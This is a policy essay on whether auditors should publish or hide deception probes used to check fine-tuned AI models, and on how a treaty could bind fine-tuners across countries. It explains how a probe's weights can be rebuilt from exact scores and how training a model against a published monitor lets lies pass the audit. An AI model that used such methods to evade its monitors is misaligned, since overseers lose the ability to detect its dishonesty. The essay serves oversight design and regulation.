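Each total gives one equation for the unknown weights. The two-activation probe has three unknowns, so three scores are enough. If the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12, the totals are about −1, 1 and −2, so b = −1 and w = (2, −1). A layer with 4,096 activations would take 4,097 exact scores, which a program could collect in an afternoon. Reporting only a pass or a fail makes reconstruction much slower. An auditor who wants to keep a probe secret therefore has to limit what it reveals about the results.

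### What publication offers

The ban covers a protected monitor's scores and those of any copy or imitation. A company that downloads a training program with an "honesty reward" can compare the reward's weights with a published probe's and see that they match. It can't make that comparison if the probe is secret, and a court would be right to hesitate before punishing it for using a monitor it couldn't identify. This problem is smaller for a probe that has never left the auditor's computers, because nobody can train on scores they haven't received.

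Publication also lets outsiders check the auditor. Suppose the auditor measured its error rate mostly on English conversations, and the probe flags honest sales talk in Portuguese three times as often as in English. A Brazilian company that kept failing the audit could demonstrate this in a day if it had access to the probe, but could only complain about the results if it didn't.

Casper and colleagues consider open methods and evaluations, as well as open weights, essential to a rigorous science of managing open models. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer, OpenAI, had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers may game evaluations with superficial safeguards. So secrecy doesn't prevent gaming if it lets each developer choose a test that its model will pass.

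Governments have another reason to want the probes published. Few would let a rival's secret probe decide whether their companies may sell a product. A government whose companies kept failing might suspect that the rival had fitted the probe to penalise them, and neither side could settle the dispute while the probe's parameters stayed secret. If the probe is published, both governments can run it on the same model and compare results.

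### What publication gives away

Publishing a probe makes evasion easier for companies that train against it themselves and for suppliers of ready-made evasion tools. Probe material on the web can also enter training data by accident.

A regulator can keep a probe secret at first and publish it later, but it cannot make a published probe secret again. If evasion turns out to be common, the regulator can stop using the probe, but it still needs a replacement that works on models people have trained against the old one.

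Secrecy also encourages companies to look for dishonesty themselves. If the six-person company doesn't know exactly how the auditor will test its assistant, the safest way to prepare is to read the assistant's conversations and remove the lies, even though running the probe would be quicker if the company had it.

### What evasion costs the fine-tuner

Suppose that passing an audit is worth 100 to a fine-tuner and that the penalty for evasion is also 100. These invented figures compare three policies:

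| Policy | Cost of evading | Chance of getting caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret probe | 80 | 50% | 80 + 0.5 × 100 = 130 |
| Published probe alone | 10 | 10% | 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 |
| Published probe plus held-out probes | 10 | 95% | 10 + 0.95 × 100 = 105 |

Evasion is profitable only if its expected cost is below 100. A secret probe deters the fine-tuner by keeping the expected cost too high. If the only probe is published, the fine-tuner can expect a profit of 80 from evasion. Adding held-out probes deters it again, even though training against the published probe costs the same as before.

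The margin in the last row is thin. If the held-out probes caught only 85% of evaders, the expected cost would fall to 95 and evasion would be profitable. The break-even point is 90%, a demanding standard for any probe. However, the table assumes that a fine-tuner keeps the 100 even if caught. If the authority withdraws the product before it earns the fine-tuner anything, the break-even point falls to 45%. An authority with mediocre held-out probes can therefore make up for much of their weakness by acting quickly.

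The secret probe may also deter less than the table suggests. The cost of 80 assumes that the fine-tuner has no probe to train against, but anyone with an open model can easily fit their own deception probe. If training against that probe costs 10 and fools the secret probe half the time, the expected cost is 60 and evasion is worthwhile. Secrecy works much better for a closed model, because outsiders can't fit a probe to it.

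A hobbyist who faces no audit would gain nothing by paying for even the cheapest evasion in the table, however easy the probe was to download.

### When a hidden rule backfires

Researchers in strategic classification design rules for people who will try to game them. In a 2016 model by Hardt and colleagues, a bank announces how it decides on loans, and applicants change whatever the bank measures if doing so costs less than a loan is worth to them. The bank anticipates this and sets a stricter rule than it otherwise would.

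Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the bank adopts the tougher rule but hides it, so that applicants have to infer it from other people's results. They compare the bank's errors under the two policies:

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

Suppose that applicants who start with a credit score of at least 50 will repay a loan and the rest won't. Suppose also that anyone will raise their score by up to 20 points to get a loan, without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank publishes a pass mark of 70, only those who start at 50 or above can reach it, and all of them will, so the bank lends to exactly the applicants who will repay.

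Now the bank hides the mark, and applicants guess that it is 65. Those who start between 50 and 65 raise their scores to 65 and stop. Those between 65 and 70 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank refuses all of them, although every one would have repaid. A guess that was off by 5 points caused errors across a range of 20. Ghalme and colleagues prove that small misunderstandings can grow in this way. In their experiments with loan data, hiding the rule could add many errors, and it disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections.

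Secrecy can also help. Suppose the bank sets the mark at 50 without accounting for gaming. If it publishes the mark, applicants who start between 30 and 50 raise their scores and get loans they won't repay. If it hides the mark and they guess 45, they stop short of 50 and the bank correctly refuses them.

Publishing a probe is more like the case where the bank sets its mark at 50. The higher mark worked because applicants could raise their scores by only 20 points. A fine-tuner with the parameters can keep pushing a probe's score down with little extra effort, so the regulator can't fix the problem with a stricter pass mark. The theoretical case for publication would apply to a probe that was hard to fool, but auditors don't yet have one they can rely on.

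The finding about poorly connected applicants applies more directly. A company that submits a hundred models for audit learns much about a secret probe, while the six-person company, with one product, learns almost nothing. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier research in which unequal access to examples of a hidden rule's decisions led to unfair outcomes between groups. Secrecy may therefore favour the companies with the most resources for evasion.

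### Should banks see the test?

American bank regulators have had a similar argument for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital each must hold. Until 2018 it described its models only in broad terms. In 2019 it began to explain certain equations and show how the models treated hypothetical loans, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

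The Federal Reserve then went much further. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it proposed to publish comprehensive documentation of the models every year and to invite comments on any material change to them and on the scenarios. The Board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The final rules closely follow the proposal, and governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against them, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

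Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). She said that banks could not plan properly around a test they did not understand, and that public feedback would make the models more reliable. She also complained that the Board had acted only after a lawsuit became inevitable. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) explains, critics had long objected that the models were in effect binding rules, which a US agency must open to public comment before adopting. Industry groups sued in December 2024. An American AI regulator that kept products off the market because of a secret probe could expect a similar challenge.

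In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and would temporarily rearrange their balance sheets to look safer. He also expected them to neglect their own risk management and rely on the Federal Reserve's models, producing a "model monoculture" in which everyone misses the same dangers. A retailer that treats one published probe as the definition of an honest assistant would create the same problem.

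Barr pointed out that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase without trying to estimate by how much. He calculated that three of the new models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion, but that figure measures the effect of changing the models, not gaming by banks. The new rules are too recent to show how banks will use the information. So the Federal Reserve's decision is a precedent for publishing a test, but it offers no evidence yet that publication is safe.

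Supporters of disclosure also question what counts as gaming. Guynn, in a paper on the Boston Fed's website, compares it to driving at 74.9 where the limit is 75, which most people would call compliance. The comparison fits some of what banks do. The difference between gaming and compliance is easier to state for an audit monitor, because it depends on whether an assistant that passes the probe still lies.

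### A formal case for secrecy

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) works out when a regulator should keep its test secret. In the paper's mathematical model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only an estimate. A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes, and one that chooses the risky asset passes only if the estimate is above a pass mark.

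If the regulator reveals a passing estimate, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows the estimate is too optimistic. If the regulator reveals nothing, the bank has to weigh its gain from the asset, u, against the cost of failing, c. With a probability p of passing, it takes the risk only if

p × u > (1 − p) × c,

so p has to exceed c/(u + c). If the asset would earn the bank 10 and failing would cost it 30, the bank needs better than a 75% chance of passing. This caution keeps it away from bad assets, but also from good ones that the regulator might misjudge. A company might likewise abandon an honest sales assistant for fear that a secret probe would flag it.

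Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, because the regulator can then make the test easier until banks stop avoiding good assets. They also show that limited disclosure, such as revealing only whether the regulator's estimate is high or low, can be better than complete secrecy. This can help when a bank loses little by failing, since the regulator would otherwise need a very hard test to keep the bank cautious. A small company that can close and reopen under another name is in much the same position as such a bank.

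Full disclosure can be the better policy when one pass mark must apply to very different banks, because no single mark gives them all the right incentive. Makers of AI products probably differ more than large banks do, which makes this the paper's best argument for publication. A regulator with full control over the consequences of failing could avoid the problem by making failure ruinous, passing nearly everyone and revealing nothing. Leitner and Williams consider such control unrealistic, and it would be especially hard to achieve over companies with little to lose.

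Their model leaves out the main danger with probes, which is that a fine-tuner can change a probe's reading by training against it. The bank in their model can decide whether to take a risk, but it cannot change the regulator's estimate of the asset. Publishing a probe's parameters is therefore riskier than publishing an estimate is in their model, and their qualified support for secrecy probably understates the case for keeping probes secret.

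### Volkswagen and the unpredictable test

Volkswagen exploited an emissions test whose details it knew. The US Environmental Protection Agency measured exhaust in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

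A week after that notice, the agency told car makers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, but did not say in advance what they would be. It also kept the published test, so car makers still had a fixed standard to design for, while the added tests could catch anyone who had met that standard dishonestly. A regulator could combine a published probe with held-out ones for the same reason.

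But Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions only when their software detected a test, so the agency could expose the cheating by changing the driving conditions. That is more like a model that behaves better when its input looks like an evaluation. The shopping assistant doesn't need to detect an audit, because training has shifted its activations in ordinary conversations too. The published probe may therefore miss its lies whatever questions the auditor asks, so the auditor has to change the probe as well as the questions.

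Volkswagen also had a lot to gain from passing emissions tests. Its case shows how far a company with a strong motive may go, but not how many fine-tuners would try to evade the probes.

### Why so many people remove safeguards

One might infer from the number of open models without working safeguards that people will defeat any protection once the tools are easy to find. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face that appeared to offer such models by 9 September 2025. They came from 1,303 accounts and had at least 43.1 million downloads. The 20 models tested complied at least partly with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

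The count is approximate because it relies on keywords, including "roleplay", which also appears in the descriptions of models with their safeguards intact. It also misses models that don't advertise the change and any that Hugging Face had already removed. The 8,608 repositories were less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site. Together they had only slightly more downloads than one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million.

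Easy tools for removing safeguards were public during this period, but the counts do not show that the tools caused the growth in modified models. The number of modified models tended to jump after companies released major new open models, and growth slowed when fewer notable ones appeared. People may have just applied familiar techniques to each new model.

They also had a motive that did not depend on anyone inspecting the model. The figures therefore show that thousands of modified models can appear when people have both the means and a reason, but they can't be used to predict how many would appear if a regulator published a deception probe and nothing depended on its score.

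A few suppliers could still spread evasion widely. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads in the study, and one account hosted 1,593 of the repositories. If passing a published probe became valuable, one skilled supplier could serve many companies that would never have worked out how to evade it themselves.

A regulator can reduce the motive to evade a probe even after publishing it. In the earlier example, evading a published probe had an expected cost of 20 and a prize of 100. Suppose retailers also required training records and an independent check, so that a low score by itself was worth only 15. Evasion would then cost more than it gained. Publication is most dangerous when buyers or regulators use a single score to decide who may sell a product.

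### Keeping some probes secret

Testing bodies already publish some of their materials and keep others secret. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In a document on its approach to evaluations that year, it said it would keep the details of its methodology confidential because others might manipulate tests they had seen. The institute was not a regulator and did not decide who could sell a product, so it had less need to explain a failing result to a company than a body enforcing the ban would have.

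Such a body could publish one probe for companies to use on their own products and hold others back for audits. The held-out probes have to differ from the published one in more than their weights. If the auditor fits them all to similar examples at the same layer, training a model against one may defeat the rest. The auditor can check this by training a copy of the model until the published probe stops flagging its lies, then testing whether the held-out probes still flag them. The 95% in the earlier example should come from an experiment like this, repeated for each base model.

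Companies also learn from repeated audits. Suppose each dishonest version of the assistant has an independent 5% chance of getting past the held-out probes, and the company may submit a new version whenever one fails. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

The auditor should therefore limit resubmissions and ask what changed between submissions. It should also give an honest company a useful explanation, such as a few of the conversations that caused the failure, without releasing scores for thousands of others.

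### Rotation and retirement

An auditor can replace its held-out probes from time to time and retest products that are already on sale, so a company that evaded one probe could still be caught by the next. Fitting a new linear probe takes little computation, but the auditor also has to measure its error rate and test it on many innocent derivatives, which takes much longer. If the auditor skips that work, it will make new false accusations each time it changes probes.

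Public consultation could slow the rotation of probes further. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels and that consulting on the models would make the stress tests stagnate. An AI regulator could avoid much of the delay by consulting once on its method and acceptable error rates, then replacing individual probes without consulting again.

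Fine-tuners may also prepare for the next probe by studying earlier ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects how much weight people give to the past, so the factor is ten when γ = 0.9. This is a worst-case result in a simplified model, and it doesn't mean that a rotating probe would make ten times as many errors. But it suggests that an auditor can't assume secrecy will help against fine-tuners.

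Once the auditor has stopped using a probe, it can publish the probe's parameters and training data. Researchers could then measure the probe's errors, and companies that had failed could check whether their results were fair. But people may use the same open base model for years, and a retired probe may closely resemble its successor, so a model trained to evade the old probe might also evade the new one. The auditor should therefore first train a copy of the model to evade the old probe, and publish that probe only if the new one still works on the copy.

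### Supervised access and fingerprints

The auditor could let some outsiders examine a secret probe under supervision before it is retired. Independent researchers could bring their own test conversations to a secure computer and take away only the overall error rates. From those rates they could tell, for example, whether the probe flags too many honest conversations in Portuguese. They should not take away individual scores, because a few thousand could reveal the probe.

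If the auditor gives supervised access only to researchers it already trusts, a company that fails the audit has little reason to accept their verdict. Companies could nominate experts who have no part in their training work, and a treaty could give each member government the right to send its own. Each additional visitor makes it more likely that the probes will leak, so the auditor should keep replacements ready.

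A company might still suspect that the auditor changed the probe after seeing its model. To rule this out, the auditor can put the probe's parameters, the pass mark and a long random string in one file, and publish only the file's hash before the audit begins. The random string prevents anyone from testing guesses about the contents. When the auditor retires the probe, it releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the published hash. The company can then run the probe on its own saved copy of the model to see whether the auditor reported the result correctly.

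An auditor could cheat by publishing hashes for a hundred probes and later revealing only the one that supports its decision. The rules should therefore require the auditor to state in advance which hash belongs to which audit, and to release every file eventually. Even then, a valid hash shows only that the auditor did not change the probe, which could still be biased.

For the six-person company, the auditor could publish the method, the error rates and one probe for routine checks, and register hashes of the held-out probes. The company would know what the law expects and could test its own work, but could not train directly against everything the auditor might use. If it failed a secret test, it might have to wait a year or more for the auditor to release the probe, and a company that small could go out of business in the meantime. The company would need a prompt appeal to an expert with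 supervised access to the probe. A foreign government would need the same if it thought the auditor had treated one of its companies unfairly.

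## How a treaty would reach fine-tuners in other countries

If the six-person company works in Brazil, a European auditor can refuse to approve its assistant but cannot make it hand over its training records. Normally only Brazil can force the company to do so, because a government's power to search offices and collect fines ends at its border. A treaty could oblige Brazil to use that power.

Treaties normally bind the states that join them, not the people or companies in those states. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state doesn't answer for private conduct unless it directed or controlled that conduct, or adopted it as its own. Suppose a treaty forbade only its member states to train models against audit monitors, and Brazil joined. If a private company in Brazil then did this independently, neither the company nor Brazil would be in breach. The treaty therefore has to require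 each member state to pass and enforce its own law against the practice, one that binds private fine-tuners.

Government bodies are an exception. In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the legal publication Lawfare. International law treats a city government as part of the state, so if Rio trained such a model against a protected monitor, Brazil itself would break the treaty.

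### The precedent of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, controls substances that private companies also make and use for lawful purposes. Under Article I, states promise never to make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do so (reproduced in *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention).

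Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to use criminal law to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do. Each state must also apply that law to its nationals abroad, but only to individuals, not companies. For example, Portugal's criminal law would have to cover a Portuguese engineer who made a nerve agent in a country outside the Convention, but would not have to cover a Portuguese company that did the same.

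States have some freedom in how they implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), from the OPCW, which oversees the Convention, lists a minimum set of laws even for countries with no chemical plants to declare, including penalties, a rule for nationals abroad and a national authority. Beyond that, each state can take account of its own industry and security. Kiribati's law, published by the legal database PacLII, counts people of Kiribati descent as citizens. States must also report the measures they have taken, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains.

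The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a production facility excludes plants that can make less than a tonne a year, but its definition of a chemical weapon has no minimum quantity. Someone who makes a few grams of nerve agent in a garage is breaking the law, even if the garage is far too small for international inspectors to monitor. A ban on training against monitors could similarly apply to every fine-tuner, while inspectors concentrated on large data centres.

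Carol Anne Bond put irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and prosecutors charged her under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a local crime because Congress had not clearly indicated that it should. A court might read a law implementing an AI treaty just as narrowly in a case about an assistant that sells shoes, so the law should state plainly that it covers small companies.

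### The same clauses for audit monitors

Rewritten for audit monitors, the two articles might read:

1. No state will train a model against a protected monitor, or release or deploy a model that it knows someone trained that way.
2. No state will help, encourage or persuade anyone else to do so. Publishing a model's weights, or a probe, for general use is not by itself help of this kind.
3. Each state will forbid the same conduct to people and companies on its territory, and to its nationals and registered companies when they act abroad. It will set suitable penalties.
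4. Each state will name an authority that can demand training records, and will share those records with another state that has good grounds for suspicion.

The exemption for labelled research models would apply here too. Unlike the Convention, this version covers companies acting abroad, because a company could otherwise register in one country and train its models in another. It also allows civil penalties instead of criminal ones.

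The exception for weights and probes is necessary because "assist" has a broad meaning. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons uses the same phrase as the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, help counts as assistance if it contributes significantly to the forbidden act and the state intends this or knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Technical know-how can qualify, and a state can breach the clause even if the forbidden act never takes place. Sweden proposed limiting the clause to intentional help, but other states did not accept this.

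Published weights clearly contribute, since nobody can fine-tune a model on their own machines without them. Knowledge is harder to show. The ICRC would infer it where the causal link is strong and the recipient's intentions are reliably indicated, as when a state supplies enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme. A developer that posts weights online has no particular recipient in mind, and nearly everyone who downloads them will use them lawfully. In the earlier example of 2,000 derivatives, the developer could be 86% sure that somebody would train against a monitor, without reason to suspect any particular person. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as knowledge, so the treaty should settle it.

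Publishing weights is also usually a private act, so Article I would not apply to it directly. But if a regulator publishes a probe, the state itself is acting. The regulator knows that some people will train against the probe, and publishing the exact parameters makes this much easier. Without an express exception, another government could accuse the regulator's state of breaking the treaty by publishing a tool meant to enforce it. The exception should not cover add-ons that mainly serve to evade the probe.

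Article VIII of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would forbid states to support research that the treaty bans in any way, including by hosting, teaching or publishing it. If the treaty's agency banned work on defeating monitors, a university could no longer publish an experiment showing that a probe fails.

### One assistant, four jurisdictions

Suppose China, Brazil, the US and the EU have all joined the treaty. A Chinese developer releases the weights, the six-person company fine-tunes the model in Brazil, an American platform hosts the resulting assistant, and retailers in the EU use it on their websites. A European auditor then finds that the assistant lies and that the published probe misses the lies.

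| Who has the duty | Who can enforce it directly | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | China | The EU can act if the developer offers the model on the European market |
| Fine-tuner | Brazil, and the home countries of any foreign staff | The EU can stop sales of the assistant |
| Hosting platform | The US | The EU can send the platform notices about illegal content |
| All three | Each state, against the party on its territory | The EU can question its retailers and ask the other states for records |

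If the treaty binds only developers, China can check whether the developer tested the model and warned people which probes were unreliable. The developer may well have done both, and China would then have nobody to punish. Brazil would have no duty to act against the company that fine-tuned the model.

If the treaty binds only fine-tuners, Brazil can demand the company's code and data, rerun the training and order the company to withdraw the assistant. The European authority has to wait for Brazil to act, and meanwhile the American platform can keep distributing the file.

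If the treaty binds only platforms, the US can order this platform to remove the assistant, but the company can still email the file to its customers. The US Constitution may also limit what the government can order. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The government could probably defend an order to remove one model after a proven breach more easily than a rule requiring permission for every upload.

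When all three have duties, the European authority can get the company's name from the retailers, then send its test results to Brazil and request the training records. If the records confirm the breach, Brazil penalises the company, and the US has the platform remove the assistant and warn people who downloaded it. China has the least to do, because the weights are public and the European auditor can test the original model without its help.

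### If one state stays outside

For the same reason, China's absence from the treaty would do the least damage in this case. The Chinese developer would have no duty to test the model or warn anyone, but auditors elsewhere could run those tests and publish the results.

Brazil's absence from the treaty would be much more serious, because the best evidence is there. If one of the company's six people were Portuguese, Portugal could prosecute that person but not the others. The EU could still require retailers to buy only from companies that open their training records to an approved auditor. A Brazilian company that wanted European customers would then have to comply even without an order from its own government, but one that sold only in Brazil could ignore the rule.

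If the US did not join the treaty, the platform could keep hosting the assistant unless European law applied to the platform. If the EU did not join, its retailers would not have to name their supplier, and Brazil might never learn of the problem.

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts pressure on non-members by restricting trade in certain chemicals with them. Trade restrictions would not work for open weights, because people in any country can download them. Members could instead refuse to recognise audits from non-member countries, which would matter to companies that export. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It encourages but does not require member states to help detect dangerous AI activity in non-member countries.

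### Treaty drafts and small training runs

Most proposals for AI treaties regulate training by how much computation it uses. Article IV of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs, which include fine-tuning, above 10^23. States would have to report any permitted run between 10^22 and 10^24 to an international agency before it began. Smaller runs would need no approval or oversight.

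The company's fine-tuning took 4.8 × 10^18 operations, which is far below both lines:

10^23 ÷ (4.8 × 10^18) ≈ 21,000

10^22 ÷ (4.8 × 10^18) ≈ 2,100

Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on the same conversations would have used 2.4 × 10^20 operations, still about one-fortieth of the reporting threshold. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, a run that reached the threshold would cost about $83,000.

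Other drafts would not cover the company either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Even the lowest is about 200 times what the company used. The paper also reports disagreement about whether computation used after the original training should count. Like the EU's rule on modified models, these thresholds are meant to catch unusually capable models, not training against monitors.

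Above the reporting threshold, though, the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give inspectors much of the evidence they need. The report must include all the training code, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. The agency can also request copies of the model during training. An inspector could therefore see whether the loss includes a probe's score. These requirements would have applied to the original developer of the company's 8-billion-parameter model, which took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train.

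*Article VIII* would also restrict research into training methods for consumer hardware. That might slow the spread of cheaper fine-tuning, but people could keep using the methods they already have.

Below the threshold, inspectors would depend on tips. *Article X* allows challenge inspections of suspected sites if a majority of the treaty's Executive Council approves. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and the agency can carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. The company's training takes about 13 hours on one chip, so it could finish and delete its records before the inspectors arrived.

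The treaty's protections for whistleblowers would be more useful. They cover employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers who report violations of the treaty in good faith, as well as family members at risk. States would have to prohibit retaliation, cancel any contract terms that forbid such reports, and offer asylum. Asylum seems unnecessary for the company's staff in a dispute about shoes, but the ban on retaliation would protect them, which California's SB 53 does not. For these protections to apply, the treaty would first have to count training against monitors as a violation.

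### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. It concludes that rules about computation in data centres cannot be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

Under the proposed scheme, a data centre produces hashes of the code, data and models it uses. Special features of the AI chips, or extra hardware on the network, ensure that the hashes are genuine. Later, the operator takes the original files to a neutral data centre that both countries have helped to build and secure. A program there confirms that the files match the hashes, checks them against the rules and reveals only the result.

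To verify a ban on training against monitors, the program could run the same search for protected probes as a fine-tuning service, though it would also miss probes used on another machine. It could also look for held-out probes without showing either country the other's secrets.

Small-scale training is harder to check because it doesn't require a data centre. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. States could exempt weaker hardware to make an agreement easier to implement, but then a significant share of AI work would not be covered. A card half as fast as the chip assumed earlier could run the company's training in about 27 hours. The scheme might not cover a company that bought a graphics card and trained at the office, even if it covered companies that rented chips in a data centre.

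The study also describes indirect verification, in which an international body judges how fully each state has written the agreed standards into its own law. Aviation, shipping and finance already have comparable systems, and states could also evaluate one another by sending experts. Indirect verification is more realistic for fine-tuners because reviewers could ask Brazil how many training records it had examined and how quickly it answered foreign requests, without visiting the six-person company.

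### Export controls after publication

States also use export controls to limit who can obtain a technology abroad. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish weights, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For fine-tuning, the obvious chokepoints are the weights before release, services that train models for customers, and rented computing power.

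US rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the government introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but later abandoned it. The requirement did not apply to open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The US has since tried to control access to models that stay on their developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal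 partly to comparable capabilities being available elsewhere.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the department treated remote access to a model as a controlled release, although in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had taken the opposite view of software used over the internet. A bill in Congress would explicitly give the department the power to control remote access.

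With that power, the US could let foreign customers use American fine-tuning services only if the services kept records of the training. This would be easier to apply than a rule about nationality, because the services already have the records. But it would not affect the six-person company, which trains on its own machine with weights it has already downloaded.

### Results or reasonable efforts

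A treaty also has to define when a government has breached it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to "adopt the necessary measures", but also to "not permit" forbidden activity in places under their control. Read strictly, "not permit" is a duty of result, which a state breaches whenever the activity takes place. Under a duty of effort, or due diligence, a state complies if it does what others can reasonably expect of it.

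Suppose 5,000 companies in Brazil sell fine-tuned models and one in 500 trains against a protected monitor. Under a duty of result, those ten companies would put Brazil in breach, however hard it tried to stop them. Other countries with large software industries would have the same problem. Their governments might refuse to join, or join and avoid looking for violations, because each one they found would count against them.

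Under a duty of effort, a government could comply by passing a law and never enforcing it. The treaty should therefore set minimum tasks that reviewers can count. It might require each state to inspect the records of 5% of these companies every year, answer foreign requests within 30 days and investigate every credible report. If each inspection took two days, Brazil's 250 inspections would take 500 working days a year, enough work for two or three full-time inspectors. The treaty could keep a duty of result for a state's own agencies, because the government controls them.

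Critics can object that either duty favours countries whose developers release no weights. Such a country has only a few companies to supervise, and those companies can see who fine-tunes their models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If a duty of result covered everything people did with those models, China would have to answer for what a company in Brazil did with them. Under a duty of effort, China would have to supervise tests and warnings that countries with only closed models could skip. It might reasonably suspect that the treaty was meant to slow its companies down.

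This objection is strong if the treaty binds developers but much weaker if it binds fine-tuners, because a country's workload then depends on how many people fine-tune models there, wherever the weights came from. A country whose developers release no weights may still have thousands of start-ups fine-tuning Qwen.

Open release also makes some checks easier, since other states can test the weights on their own computers, while inspectors need the developer's permission to test a closed model. The treaty could even out the burden by requiring developers of closed models to give inspectors more access and by sharing the cost of testing open models among all members.

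National policies on open models may also change before negotiators finish a treaty. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Beijing had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to China's best models. But President Xi Jinping called that month for both open source and "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not decided how to balance them. The treaty should therefore attach duties to each release of weights, whichever country it comes from, because China may not always publish its models and America may not always keep its best ones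 closed.
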